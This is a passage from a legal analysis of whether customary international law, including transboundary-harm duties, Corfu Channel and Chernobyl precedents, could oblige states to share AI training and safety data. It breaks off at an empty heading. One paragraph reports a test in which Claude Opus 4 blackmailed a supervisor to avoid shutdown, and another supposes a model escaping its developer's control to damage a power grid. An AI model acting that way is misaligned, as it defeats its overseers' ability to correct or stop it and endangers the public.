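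China is much more supportive of international institutions. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). In a position paper two months earlier, China proposed a global system for testing and grading the cybersecurity risks of large AI models, as Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reports. Such a system would need some safety data.

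But the same paper insists on "digital sovereignty" and each country's right to choose its own path in AI. China could support international testing standards while running every test at home. Its record in private talks also suggests caution. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites attendees of a 2024 meeting in Switzerland who said that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese delegation treated it as academic and brought up US export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap.

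Fu also told the Council that the World AI Cooperation Organization, set up in Shanghai on China's initiative, is the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. He described it as an open platform that more countries should join and did not claim that it could demand data about developers. Any reporting duties in its founding agreement would bind only its members.

China has therefore neither objected to the candidate rule nor accepted it, whereas the United States has arguably objected. A state can call for a future system of oversight while believing that no duty exists today.

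### What objections do to a forming rule

Custom can form without every state taking part, but it does need the states most involved in an activity, which lawyers call "specially affected states". The commentary gives the example of a rule on foreign investment, which can't be identified without looking at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. For the candidate rule, the equivalent of the capital exporters would be the states that host frontier developers, above all the United States and China. States exposed to the risks have an interest too, but those with no large developer have had no chance to disclose anything about one. Even a hundred such states could therefore support the rule without adding any examples of disclosure.

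A state's general power has no bearing on whether it is specially affected. A small country that hosted D would be, while a large country with no AI industry might not be, at least as a supplier of data.

If the United States and China both refused to disclose AI information, the practice of sharing it would not be representative and there would probably be no customary rule. Neither would need an exemption, and another non-signatory state would benefit from their refusal without having to object. The International Court of Justice met a comparable problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Many states had supported resolutions against the weapons, but others still relied on them for deterrence, and the Court concluded that this reliance hampered the emergence of a specific customary ban on their use.

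Persistent objection would matter if China, Britain, France, Canada and most other countries with significant developers began to answer the body's requests as a legal duty, and only the United States refused. The rule might form despite the refusal. To be exempt, the United States would then have to prove that it had objected in time, clearly, openly and persistently.

American statements since 2025 would pass most of that test. Officials made them to other governments on several occasions, before any rule existed. The statements are weakest on clarity. A refusal to accept "global governance" seems broad enough to cover compulsory reporting to an international body, but one could argue that supplying facts is different from submitting to control, especially as Washington has agreed to warn China about incidents. A careful government would add a sentence rejecting any customary duty to report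 on its developers. It would need to repeat this only when silence might suggest that it had changed its mind.

The warnings to China do not seriously undermine the United States' objection, because a state can agree to share certain information with one country and consistently deny that it owes information to anyone else. Earlier US support for Bletchley does little to weaken the objection either, because the United States had not accepted the candidate rule then. But the United States would permanently lose its exemption from the rule if a later administration answered the body's requests because it believed the law required it to.

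N's refusal alone is less likely than the United States' to stop a rule from forming, so N may well need the exemption for persistent objectors. To qualify, it would have to object before the body's practice was well established. Some governments and scholars doubt that this exemption should exist, but the Commission considers the doctrine widely accepted.

### Could a customary duty form quickly?

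AI has become a prominent diplomatic issue unusually quickly. Speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. If governments now agreed on a duty to disclose, it seems odd that they should have to wait decades for it to become customary law.

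The best precedent is early space law. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the satellite passed over many countries without asking permission. Governments did not protest the lack of consent, although aircraft need it to enter another state's airspace. In December 1963, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that outer space was free for all states to explore and use, and that no state could claim sovereignty there. The American delegate said the declaration's principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it. The declaration came just over six years after Sputnik and more than three years before the Outer Space Treaty.

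In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng made the radical argument that custom could in principle be instant, because it depended on states agreeing on the law, and repeated practice was only evidence of their agreement. On his view, a unanimous resolution stating a legal duty to disclose AI information could bind N the day it was adopted.

The International Law Commission rejects Cheng's approach. Custom need not be old, but some time must pass for a practice to emerge, and "there is no such thing as 'instant custom'". The approach also makes it hard to distinguish what governments accept as law from what they merely support, because states often vote for resolutions on the grounds that they are not binding.

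Even if the Commission is too strict, AI lacks the conditions that let space law develop so quickly. Both space powers wanted the freedom to operate satellites, exercised it, and supported the declaration. Other countries only had to tolerate satellites overhead. A duty to share AI information would require host states to collect valuable information from their own companies and give it away, and one of the two leading hosts denounces the whole idea of international control.

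Space law also had a disclosure rule, which developed much more slowly. In 1961, the General Assembly called on states to send the UN information about objects they launched into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union both started doing so in 1962. Governments still thought they needed a separate Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975 and made registration compulsory for its parties. States outside the convention can still send launch data under the 1961 resolution, and the UN treats those submissions as voluntary. The duty to report launches therefore came through a treaty, even though the UN had requested the information, the facts were simple and both superpowers had cooperated early.

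### What practice would have to appear

For custom to contain a duty to share AI information, an international body would first have to ask states for compute and safety data, and a wide range of states, including most of those that host leading developers, would have to provide it. Replies from states that are not party to the body's founding treaty would be particularly valuable evidence, since no treaty duty could explain them. The body could keep the data confidential, but the fact of disclosure would have to be public.

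The replies would also have to be reasonably uniform. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a ten-mile limit for closing off bays as a general rule, because some states used it and others used different limits. AI reporting could easily vary in the same way. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, whereas California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. If one country sent the body chip counts, another sent only incident reports and a third sent whatever its companies had already published, they would be cooperating regularly without following a common rule about what to disclose.

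Governments would then have to say why they were disclosing the information. The clearest evidence would be a foreign ministry telling the body that customary law requires its government to answer, or a parliament passing a reporting law expressly to meet that duty. If M complained that N had broken international law by withholding D's chip count, and other governments made similar complaints elsewhere, their protests would also suggest that they regarded disclosure as more than a courtesy.

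The practice would not have to be perfectly consistent. A refusal can support a rule, depending on the reason a state gives. If N replied that it owed the body D's test results but could withhold them under a security exception, it would be accepting the duty and disputing only its scope. If N sent all the results "as a courtesy", that would be weaker evidence of a duty.

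## Duties to prevent cross-border harm and to cooperate

Customary law requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm in other states. Courts have derived duties about information from this rule, though custom has no established rule about AI data. A state must assess a risky project before it goes ahead, and sometimes it must also warn its neighbours and discuss the project with them. If these duties cover D's training run, N may have to tell M about it, even though N has never joined an AI treaty.

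N is the "state of origin", the legal term for the state where the risky activity takes place. It must act with due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably available to it. It does not have to guarantee that those measures prevent all harm, so N could fulfill its duty and D's model could still cause harm in M.

### What courts have required

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, traces the duty to prevent cross-border harm to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes such injury in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to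 make sure the company complied.

M could cite this award to show that N is responsible for what it lets a private company do. The award is otherwise of limited use to M, because the fumes had been causing damage for years, while D's training run has not harmed anyone. The tribunal also did not establish a general duty to assess a project or announce it in advance.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached the procedure in a 1975 treaty with Argentina when it authorised two mills on their shared river. The treaty required each state to report such plans through a joint river commission before going ahead. The Court did not find that the mill then operating had polluted the river unlawfully. It also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across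 a border. The state must carry out the assessment before the project starts, but it can decide what the assessment contains.

The duty to assess therefore no longer depended on a treaty. Uruguay's duty to notify Argentina still depended on one, so *Pulp Mills* alone would not oblige N to tell M anything.

The Court supplied that step in 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about works along the San Juan River. A state must first check whether its project risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm.

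The Court found that Nicaragua's dredging of the river posed no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua had not needed to assess the work fully or notify Costa Rica. Costa Rica's road, which ran for about 160 kilometres, much of it close to the river, did pose such a risk. Costa Rica broke the law by failing to assess it, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. M could rely on this ruling to show that a state can breach the duty to assess before anyone proves damage.

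But the Court declined to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never done the assessment that had to come first. A similar ruling against N would establish that N should have examined D's training run, but not that N owed M the results.

The International Court of Justice's *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022) is the most recent judgment in this line, and it matters most for the level of risk. Chile and Bolivia share the Silala River but had no treaty governing its use. Chile argued that Bolivia had a customary duty to exchange information about the possible effects of planned measures, relying on Article 11 of the UN Watercourses Convention, which neither country had ratified. The two sides disagreed about what the article meant and whether it reflected custom, according to the American Society of International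 Law.

The Court sided with Bolivia. It found that custom requires a state to notify and consult its neighbour only about planned activities that risk significant harm to that neighbour, and that Bolivia's small works along the river posed no such risk. Chile's argument resembles one an AI body would like to make, that states should share information about a technology's possible effects before anyone knows how serious they are. If custom does not require this of two countries that share a river, it is unlikely to require it of N.

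### The procedure in the 2001 draft articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out a much fuller procedure than the courts have. The Commission drafted the articles as a treaty, but states have never adopted one based on them. In 2007 the General Assembly commended the articles to the attention of governments. They bind N only where they match customary law.

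The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant cross-border harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. The articles cover both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of significant harm. The Commission judges the risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot avoid the procedure by failing to investigate the risk. This definition would suit a claim about advanced AI, where M might think a catastrophe unlikely but too serious to ignore.

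Under Article 6, such activities would need N's authorisation. Article 7 requires N to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other states. D would probably write the assessment, since companies usually do, but the Commission expects the government to designate an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. N therefore could not simply forward D's assurance that the model was safe.

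If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm to M, Article 8 requires N to notify M in good time and send it the available technical information on which the assessment is based. According to the commentary, this includes raw data and N's own analysis, as well as relevant data that becomes available later. N must then wait up to six months for M's response before deciding on authorisation.

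M can demand only "available" information. N must pass on information that someone has developed in relation to the activity, but it does not have to run new tests for M. If D's assessment used the number of chips and the planned FLOP to estimate the danger, M would get both figures. If D had relied only on tests of an earlier model, M would get those results. M would therefore receive little information if the assessment was thin, although it could argue that N had not assessed the risk diligently.

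Article 9 gives either state the right to request consultations about preventive measures. The two must agree on a reasonable timetable at the start and look for a solution that balances their interests. Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the standards that the state that might be harmed applies to the same activity at home. M would therefore have a stronger case for asking N to restrain D if it already banned or licensed large training runs under the AI treaty than if it let its own developers carry them out freely.

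If the talks fail, N may still authorise the run, but it must take M's interests into account. The Commission wanted to prevent empty consultations without giving one state a right to block another's industry.

Article 11 covers M's situation, in which the state of origin has sent no notification. If M has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the activity may involve a risk of significant harm to it, M can ask N to apply Article 8, attaching a documented explanation. If N concludes that it has no duty to notify, it must say so within a reasonable time and document its reasons. If M is still dissatisfied, it can require prompt consultations. During the consultations, if M asks, N must arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

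Once the activity is under way, Article 12 requires both states to exchange available information relevant to preventing harm. The exchange must be timely but has no fixed schedule. It can continue after the activity ends if a danger remains, as with nuclear waste. For AI, a court would have to decide whether the "activity" ends when training stops or continues while D stores and sells the model. The second reading seems more sensible because most of the harm M fears would come from the finished model.

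The cases support some of these steps much more than others:

| Step | What N would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment (Article 7) | Assess possible harm to other states before authorising the run | Custom for environmental risks; N chooses the content |
| Notification (Article 8) | Warn M | Custom for environmental risks, if the assessment confirms a significant risk and notice is needed to choose preventive measures |
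| Technical file (Article 8) | Send the data and analysis behind the assessment | Good faith may require some of it; the full duty is a proposal |
| Waiting period (Article 8) | Delay authorisation for up to six months | Proposal |
| Consultation (Article 9) | Discuss preventive measures in good faith | Custom on the same conditions as notification; the detailed procedure is a proposal |
| Request by a worried state (Article 11) | Notify M, or refuse with documented reasons | Proposal, though some treaties contain similar rules |
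| Continuing exchange (Article 12) | Keep sharing relevant information | Proposal as a general duty; *Pulp Mills* requires continued monitoring, which is a narrower duty |

The steps that would give M the most information are mostly proposals. The customary duty to notify could require N to warn M that a project is dangerous, but no judgment has held that custom alone obliges a state to hand over a complete technical file.

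### M's request about D's training run

Suppose that N accepts the draft articles and agrees that they cover AI. M writes to N about D's planned run and asks N to apply Article 8. The commentary requires M to have a serious and substantiated belief; a vague fear is not enough. M does not have to prove that harm will occur or is even likely, since the article says only that the activity "may involve" a risk.

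M could begin by using D's chip purchases to estimate the largest run D could carry out. But the size of a run does not by itself show that it threatens M. M would also need evidence about what a model of that size might do, such as published tests of D's earlier models or of similar ones. For example, Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites Anthropic's report that, in a test scenario, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. This would support a claim that such systems can behave dangerously, but N would reply that D had built a different model with different safeguards.

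M needs evidence of the risk, but the best evidence is the information it is asking for. Article 11 partly solves this by setting a low threshold for a request. It also requires N to document its reasons for refusing, so even a refusal gives M some information. If N replied that D's run was safe because it used too few chips to produce a dangerous model, M would expect N to say how many. N could still give a more general explanation, and M would then have to decide whether to ask for consultations.

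Timing is a further problem. Developers seldom publish how long their newest runs take, but DeepSeek reported that the main training phase of its V3 model took less than two months in 2024. The formula given earlier gives a rough estimate for larger runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, 5 × 10^26 in just under five months, and about 6 × 10^26 in six months.

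The six-month wait could thus be longer than the run itself. If M received notice before N authorised the run, the wait would give it time to study the file, though D would complain about falling half a year behind its competitors. If M discovered the run after it had started, N could reply two months later, when training was over, and argue that this was a "reasonable time". M would do better to write when D starts building the data centre. It would then have less evidence of what the model could do, but much more time to get an answer.

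The body could not make this request itself, because Article 11 gives that right to "a State" that the activity may harm. Under Article 4, the states concerned are to seek help from competent international organisations where necessary, and the commentary on Article 12 suggests using such organisations to exchange information that affects many states. The body could therefore help M prepare its explanation, and N could agree to send the data through it, though N would still owe its duty to M.

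D would have no duty under these articles either. The Commission says that where a private company runs the activity, the state must adopt and apply suitable rules. If N had no law that let it obtain D's test results, M could complain that N had failed to regulate D, but not that D had broken international law by withholding them.

### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

In a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states' customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the global climate as well as pollution that crosses borders. The opinion itself is not binding, but it describes customary duties that bind states.

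Several passages would help M if they applied to AI. In paragraph 282, the Court said that a state's rules must regulate private as well as public operators, with effective monitoring and enforcement. A government that only published voluntary guidelines for a dangerous industry would probably not meet this standard. In paragraph 283, the Court added that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. It made allowance for states that lack the capacity to do so, but N, which hosts a company able to train frontier models, could not easily claim to be one of them.

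On the Court's approach, N's failure to collect D's data might itself show a lack of diligence.

The Court also said that a state fails to meet its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 294), a phrase taken from a 2011 opinion by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The standard is attractive for AI because experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. However, a plausible risk may oblige N to investigate but not to notify M. The 2015 judgment tied notification to an assessment that confirms a significant risk, and the climate opinion refers back to that judgment.

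The Court said in paragraph 299 that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult other states, namely where planned activities create a risk of significant harm and other states need to be involved in deciding how to prevent it. The Court went slightly further for climate change, finding notification particularly warranted for information that states need in order to cooperate meaningfully. An AI body could argue that compute data meet this description, since states cannot jointly limit training runs they don't know about. But the Court based this extension on the specific way climate change occurs, and it did not mention reports to a treaty body.

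### The duty to cooperate

The Court treated cooperation to protect the environment as a customary duty in its own right. In *Silala*, it had called the duty to cooperate an important complement to the other obligations of states that share a river. Paragraphs 301 to 308 of the climate opinion apply this reasoning to the climate, which all states share. States must make sustained, good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, but they don't have to conclude treaties and have some discretion over how to cooperate.

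They may not use that discretion as an excuse to do nothing, or present what they do as a purely voluntary contribution that nobody else may examine. In the AI case, this could weaken N's possible precaution of labeling every disclosure a courtesy. The label would still help to show that N had not accepted a duty to send that particular data. But if a customary duty to cooperate already applied, N could not remove it by calling its conduct voluntary.

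Even then, a duty to cooperate would not settle what N must disclose. N could negotiate safety standards with other governments, warn them directly about dangerous models and take part in joint research without giving the body D's chip count. M might reasonably object that this was not enough, but it would have to show that good-faith cooperation required the chip count in particular, and the Court has left states a choice of means.

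### What paragraph 315 means for non-parties

Paragraph 315 of the opinion resembles the rule an AI body would need. The Court said that customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. A non-party may in some cases meet these duties by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. A non-party that does not cooperate in this way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices comply with custom.

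In *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the lawyer Markus Gehring reads this strictly and finds it hard to see how a state could comply without participating fully in the climate treaties or cooperating closely with their parties. If a court took the same view of AI, N would be under considerable pressure to work with the body.

But the passage is about how a state shows that it has complied, and it does not make the treaty's reporting rules binding on a state that never accepted them. Suppose a court applied paragraph 315 to AI, and M brought a case after N ignored the body's letter. N would have to show that it was taking proper care over D's training run. It might produce a national licensing law, records of inspections and its warnings to neighbouring governments. If the court found these sufficient, N would win without having answered the body.

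Working with the body could give N a fairly simple way to show its diligence. If N stayed silent, it would have to build its own case, and might even need to reveal some of the information it had withheld. N therefore has a practical reason to answer, but only if it expects to have to defend its conduct before a court or other governments.

The Court also had far more evidence of state practice on climate than it would have on AI. Almost every state had joined the main climate treaties, and the Court could use their general practice over three decades to determine what custom required. An AI treaty with twenty parties would provide much less evidence of general state practice. If the United States and China stayed out, a court would struggle to treat the remaining parties' practice as the standard for all states.

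### Whether these duties cover AI at all

The draft articles and the climate opinion have different limits. The articles cover harm to people, property and the environment, but only if it arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to keep the subject manageable and specifically to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policies. The articles would therefore not cover job losses in M caused by D's model, or propaganda that changed how people in M voted.

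Damage to M's power grid is a harder case because it would be physical but caused through software. The Commission said that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the risk of an accidental explosion is a consequence of storing the weapons, but the risk that someone will later use them in a war is not.

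The example seems to separate AI misuse from AI accidents. If D's model helped a criminal attack the grid, the harm would depend on the criminal's decision, much as a war depends on a decision to use the weapons. If the model escaped D's control and damaged the grid without anyone directing it to, the case would be closer to an explosion. N could still object that explosives are dangerous because of their physical properties, whereas a model is dangerous because of what it can do with a computer connection. M would be unwise to assume that a court would accept the comparison.

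The limit in the draft articles does not prove that custom has the same limit, since Article 18 preserves any other customary duties. But the Court's modern judgments are little help because they all concern the environment. The climate opinion likewise describes duties to prevent environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment. M would need to show that similar duties apply to harm from software.

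The Court could also rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. AI has no body of evidence with the same standing, though the UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually provide one. If its forty experts found that certain training runs carried serious risks, N would find it harder to dismiss M's concerns, but a legal rule covering those risks would still be needed.

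### Arguments for extending them

No treaty specifically governs solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Sulyok (2025) argues in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* that states developing it must still respect the customary duty of prevention, even before any harm has occurred. The same could be true of AI, since custom can cover a technology without naming it.

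Sulyok acknowledges that no court had yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty without material harm. In the 2015 road case, however, Costa Rica breached the related duty to assess risk even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Sulyok's point holds better for the substantive duty to prevent harm. Her comparison also has a weakness for AI, because geoengineering would act directly on the environment.

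Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid this difficulty by starting from human rights. They argue that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. Their argument combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They regard this principle as a general principle of international law.

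The climate opinion gives Druzin and his co-authors some support, because the Court accepted that precaution helps determine what due diligence requires. But the Court used precaution to interpret an existing duty of prevention, whereas they need it to help extend the right to life to a danger that no human rights treaty mentions. Even if they are right, their conclusion is that N must regulate D. N could do this by requiring D to report its training runs to a national regulator, and it would not have to pass the reports on to M or the body.

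Just Security makes the more modest claim that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they let companies develop or deploy AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks with little human supervision) on their territory. The duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other states. It would fit D's case well because it includes development and does not depend on environmental damage.

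The post also recognises that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because N can know that agents of that type can attack computers without foreseeing exactly which computer one will attack. The word "arguably" is more of a problem for M, because the existence of such a general duty of care was disputed well before there were AI agents.

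### The dispute over cyberspace

Lawyers have argued for years about whether a state must take due care to stop harmful cyber operations from its territory. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017 by a group of experts with support from a NATO-affiliated centre, says it must. The manual relies heavily on a sentence in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment about states knowingly allowing others to use their territory for unlawful acts.

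Kenny (2023) rejects this. In his view, due diligence is a standard for performing some other duty, which lawyers call a primary rule, and cannot create a duty by itself. A state must diligently prevent environmental harm because a rule about environmental harm exists. He points out that the Court, in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, warned that duties to prevent differ from one instrument to another and that it was not setting a standard for all of them. Anyone who claims that N must exercise due diligence over AI therefore has to identify the primary rule that requires it.

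Kenny also relies on what governments have said. In 2015 and 2021, UN groups of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts, but listed this among voluntary, non-binding norms. The 2021 group included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. In a parallel UN process open to every state, governments could not agree to mention due diligence in the main report. Kenny knows of no state that has defended its networks because it believed due diligence legally required it to.

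He is persuasive that a primary rule is needed, but governments' positions are less settled than he suggests. Several, including France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, have said that due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. The African Union and the European Union published common positions in 2024 that also treat it as one. Israel has denied that state practice supports such a rule, and Britain has said there is not yet enough practice to establish one.

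Some practical objections are also weaker for AI. Kenny notes that internet traffic crosses many countries, and a government may not know that a harmful operation is passing through its networks. But D's training run takes place in large, fixed facilities that N can find and inspect. If states accepted a duty of care for cyber operations, it would be easier to apply to D's data centre than to data passing through N.

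The legal gap would remain. A duty to stop known cyberattacks would oblige N to act if someone was using D's model to attack M, but it would not clearly oblige N to assess a model that D had not yet trained, let alone send M the assessment. Those duties come from environmental law, and M would have to show that states had also accepted them for AI.

### Information from environmental assessments

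M may be able to get some compute data by asking about D's electricity use, without proving that AI is dangerous. In the climate opinion, the Court considered it important for states to assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects. A large data centre with its own gas-fired power station might be such a project. At a constant output of one gigawatt, the power station would emit more than three million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

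The assessment would have to estimate the site's energy use, from which M could estimate the number of chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. That number would give M an upper limit on D's computing power at the site.

N would not automatically have to send M the assessment. It would have to notify M only in the circumstances the Court described, and many data centres would be too small to raise the issue. But N might publish the assessment under its own planning laws. M could then read it without making a request, though it would not cover D's safety tests.

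## Requests for an explanation after an incident

Customary law gives an international AI body a stronger basis for requesting information after an incident. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered what a state must do when asked about an unlawful act on its territory. The judgment contains the closest thing in customary law to a duty to answer, though it covers much less than an AI body would want to know.

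### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters while passing between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain said the explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines in the channel, which the navy had previously swept and considered safe. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines or had let Yugoslavia lay them. It could prove neither, and the Court never established who laid them.

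Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania denied knowing about them. The Court said that a state may have to explain an act contrary to international law that occurred on its territory or in its waters. It cannot avoid such a request by replying only that it does not know what happened or who was responsible. It may, "up to a certain point", have to give details of how it has used its means of information and inquiry.

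The details concern the state's own efforts to find out what happened. If D's model had attacked M's computers, N might have to tell M whether it had questioned D's staff and examined the model's activity logs, and perhaps what it had learned. The Court did not go so far as to say that a state must hand over records such as these logs.

The Court did not explain where the "certain point" lies. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, not for failing to explain itself, and used the passage on explanations while deciding whether Albania had known of the danger. M could cite the passage as a statement of custom, but the case contains no ruling that a bad explanation is itself a breach.

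### When a court may draw inferences from silence

Because a state may not know about everything that happens on its territory, the Court held that territorial control alone neither makes the state responsible nor shifts the burden of proof onto it. But that control often keeps the victim state from reaching direct evidence, so the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

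Some of that evidence was Albania's failure to complain about the minefield. In November 1946, Albania sent two telegrams to the UN Secretary-General. The first protested against the British minesweeping without mentioning the minefield, and the second did not protest against whoever had laid it. Mining Albanian waters without permission would have seriously violated Albania's sovereignty, so one would expect a complaint. Albania also did not investigate the explosions, whereas Greece immediately set up a commission to do so. The Court thought this behaviour would make sense if Albania had known about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

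The physical evidence supported the same conclusion. Albania had been watching the channel closely since at least May 1946, when its coastal guns fired towards two British cruisers. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken two to two and a half hours, and that the minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. In a visibility test the experts ran on a moonless night in January 1949, observers at one of the Albanian posts clearly saw and heard a small motor ship with its lights out.

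The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. Albania therefore had a duty to warn shipping, based on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. Even if the mines had been laid the night before, Albania would have had time to warn the British ships, because its lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

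Judge Zoričić dissented because he thought the majority had relied on conjecture. He argued that Albania's odd diplomatic behaviour proved little, since its government was new and had no experience of international practice, and that nobody knew what the weather had been like when the mines were laid. His objection is reasonable for AI too. A government with no specialist AI agency might say nothing for weeks because it did not understand what a model had done.

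Britain also withheld evidence. The Court asked for naval orders that might have shown whether the ships were on a spying mission, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events suggested. Albania's silence counted against it because the lookout posts and the experts' test supported the same conclusion. M could not expect a court to assume the worst about D's model just because N had not answered a letter.

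If N refused to explain an incident, M would not be entitled to send officers into D's data centre to seize the logs either. Britain had swept the channel in November without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court accepted that Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties after the explosions was an extenuating circumstance, but it held unanimously that the operation had violated Albanian sovereignty. It rejected any right to intervene in another state to collect evidence, a right that in practice only powerful states could use.

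### What M would have to show

To make such a request, M would need to identify a past act that was contrary to its rights. An alarming test result at D would not be enough, because a model that misbehaves inside D's laboratory has not yet done anything to M.

M would also have to connect the act to N's territory. This was easy with mines moored 500 metres from the Albanian coast. It is harder with AI, because a company in one country may run a model on rented computers in another, and the model may act on a server in a third. M would have to show where the model ran, or at least where the people controlling it worked. A state whose networks only carried some of the traffic would have much less to explain.

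The request would also have to come from M. The Court did not specify who may call for an explanation, but it allowed inferences because victims have difficulty getting proof, so the injured state is the obvious candidate. The body could help M analyse the evidence and draft the questions. It would have a complaint of its own only if it were the victim, for example because D's model had broken into the body's servers.

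The Court set no minimum amount of damage for requesting an explanation. M could therefore ask about a minor incident, but it would be harder to persuade a court that N had to conduct an elaborate inquiry.

### What the Soviet Union told its neighbours about Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster tested whether states thought they had a right to information after an accident. A reactor at the Soviet nuclear plant exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident, and the officials said they had no information. That evening, the Soviet news agency TASS admitted the accident in a statement of a few sentences that gave no radiation levels.

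Neighbouring governments wanted to know how much radiation had escaped, whether more would follow and what precautions to take. The IAEA also sought information, although it had no general power to investigate accidents. In early May the Soviet government invited the agency's director general, Hans Blix, to visit, and agreed to send it daily readings from seven monitoring stations. A full technical account came only in late August, when Soviet scientists presented a report of nearly 400 pages to experts in Vienna.

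On 5 May, the G7 leaders declared that every country was responsible for promptly providing detailed and complete information about nuclear accidents. They accepted that responsibility for their own countries and criticised the Soviet Union for failing to meet it. Their declaration is useful evidence of *opinio juris*, though they did not say whether the responsibility was legal or where it came from. In the same statement, they called for a convention that would commit its parties to report accidents.

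Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, answered the criticism on television in mid-May. He claimed that his government had passed on information as soon as it had reliable facts. He was disputing that the Soviet Union had been late, and did not argue that its neighbours had no right to be told. However, no government brought a formal legal claim against the Soviet Union, so no court had to decide whether custom had required it to give notice.

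States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force a month later. They could move quickly partly because the drafters had voluntary guidelines to start from, which the IAEA had published in 1985. Gorbachev had also proposed a system of prompt warnings. Even governments that believed in a customary duty to warn had reason to want a treaty, since custom did not settle which accidents counted, what a warning should contain or who should receive it.

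Under the convention, if an accident may release radiation across a border at a level that matters for another state's safety, the party where it happens must immediately notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the states that may be affected. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, then further available information such as the likely cause and radiation readings. If an affected party asks for more, the notifying party must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. The convention does not require parties to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

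The IAEA receives warnings under this convention and passes them on. An AI body might want a similar role, but the agency has its role by treaty. The argument for a customary duty to warn of emergencies has grown stronger since 1986, and the International Law Commission included such a duty in Article 17 of its 2001 draft articles on cross-border harm. That duty would help M if D lost control of a dangerous model, but it would not help the body collect reports about models that were working normally.

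### The breach of the Medicare portal

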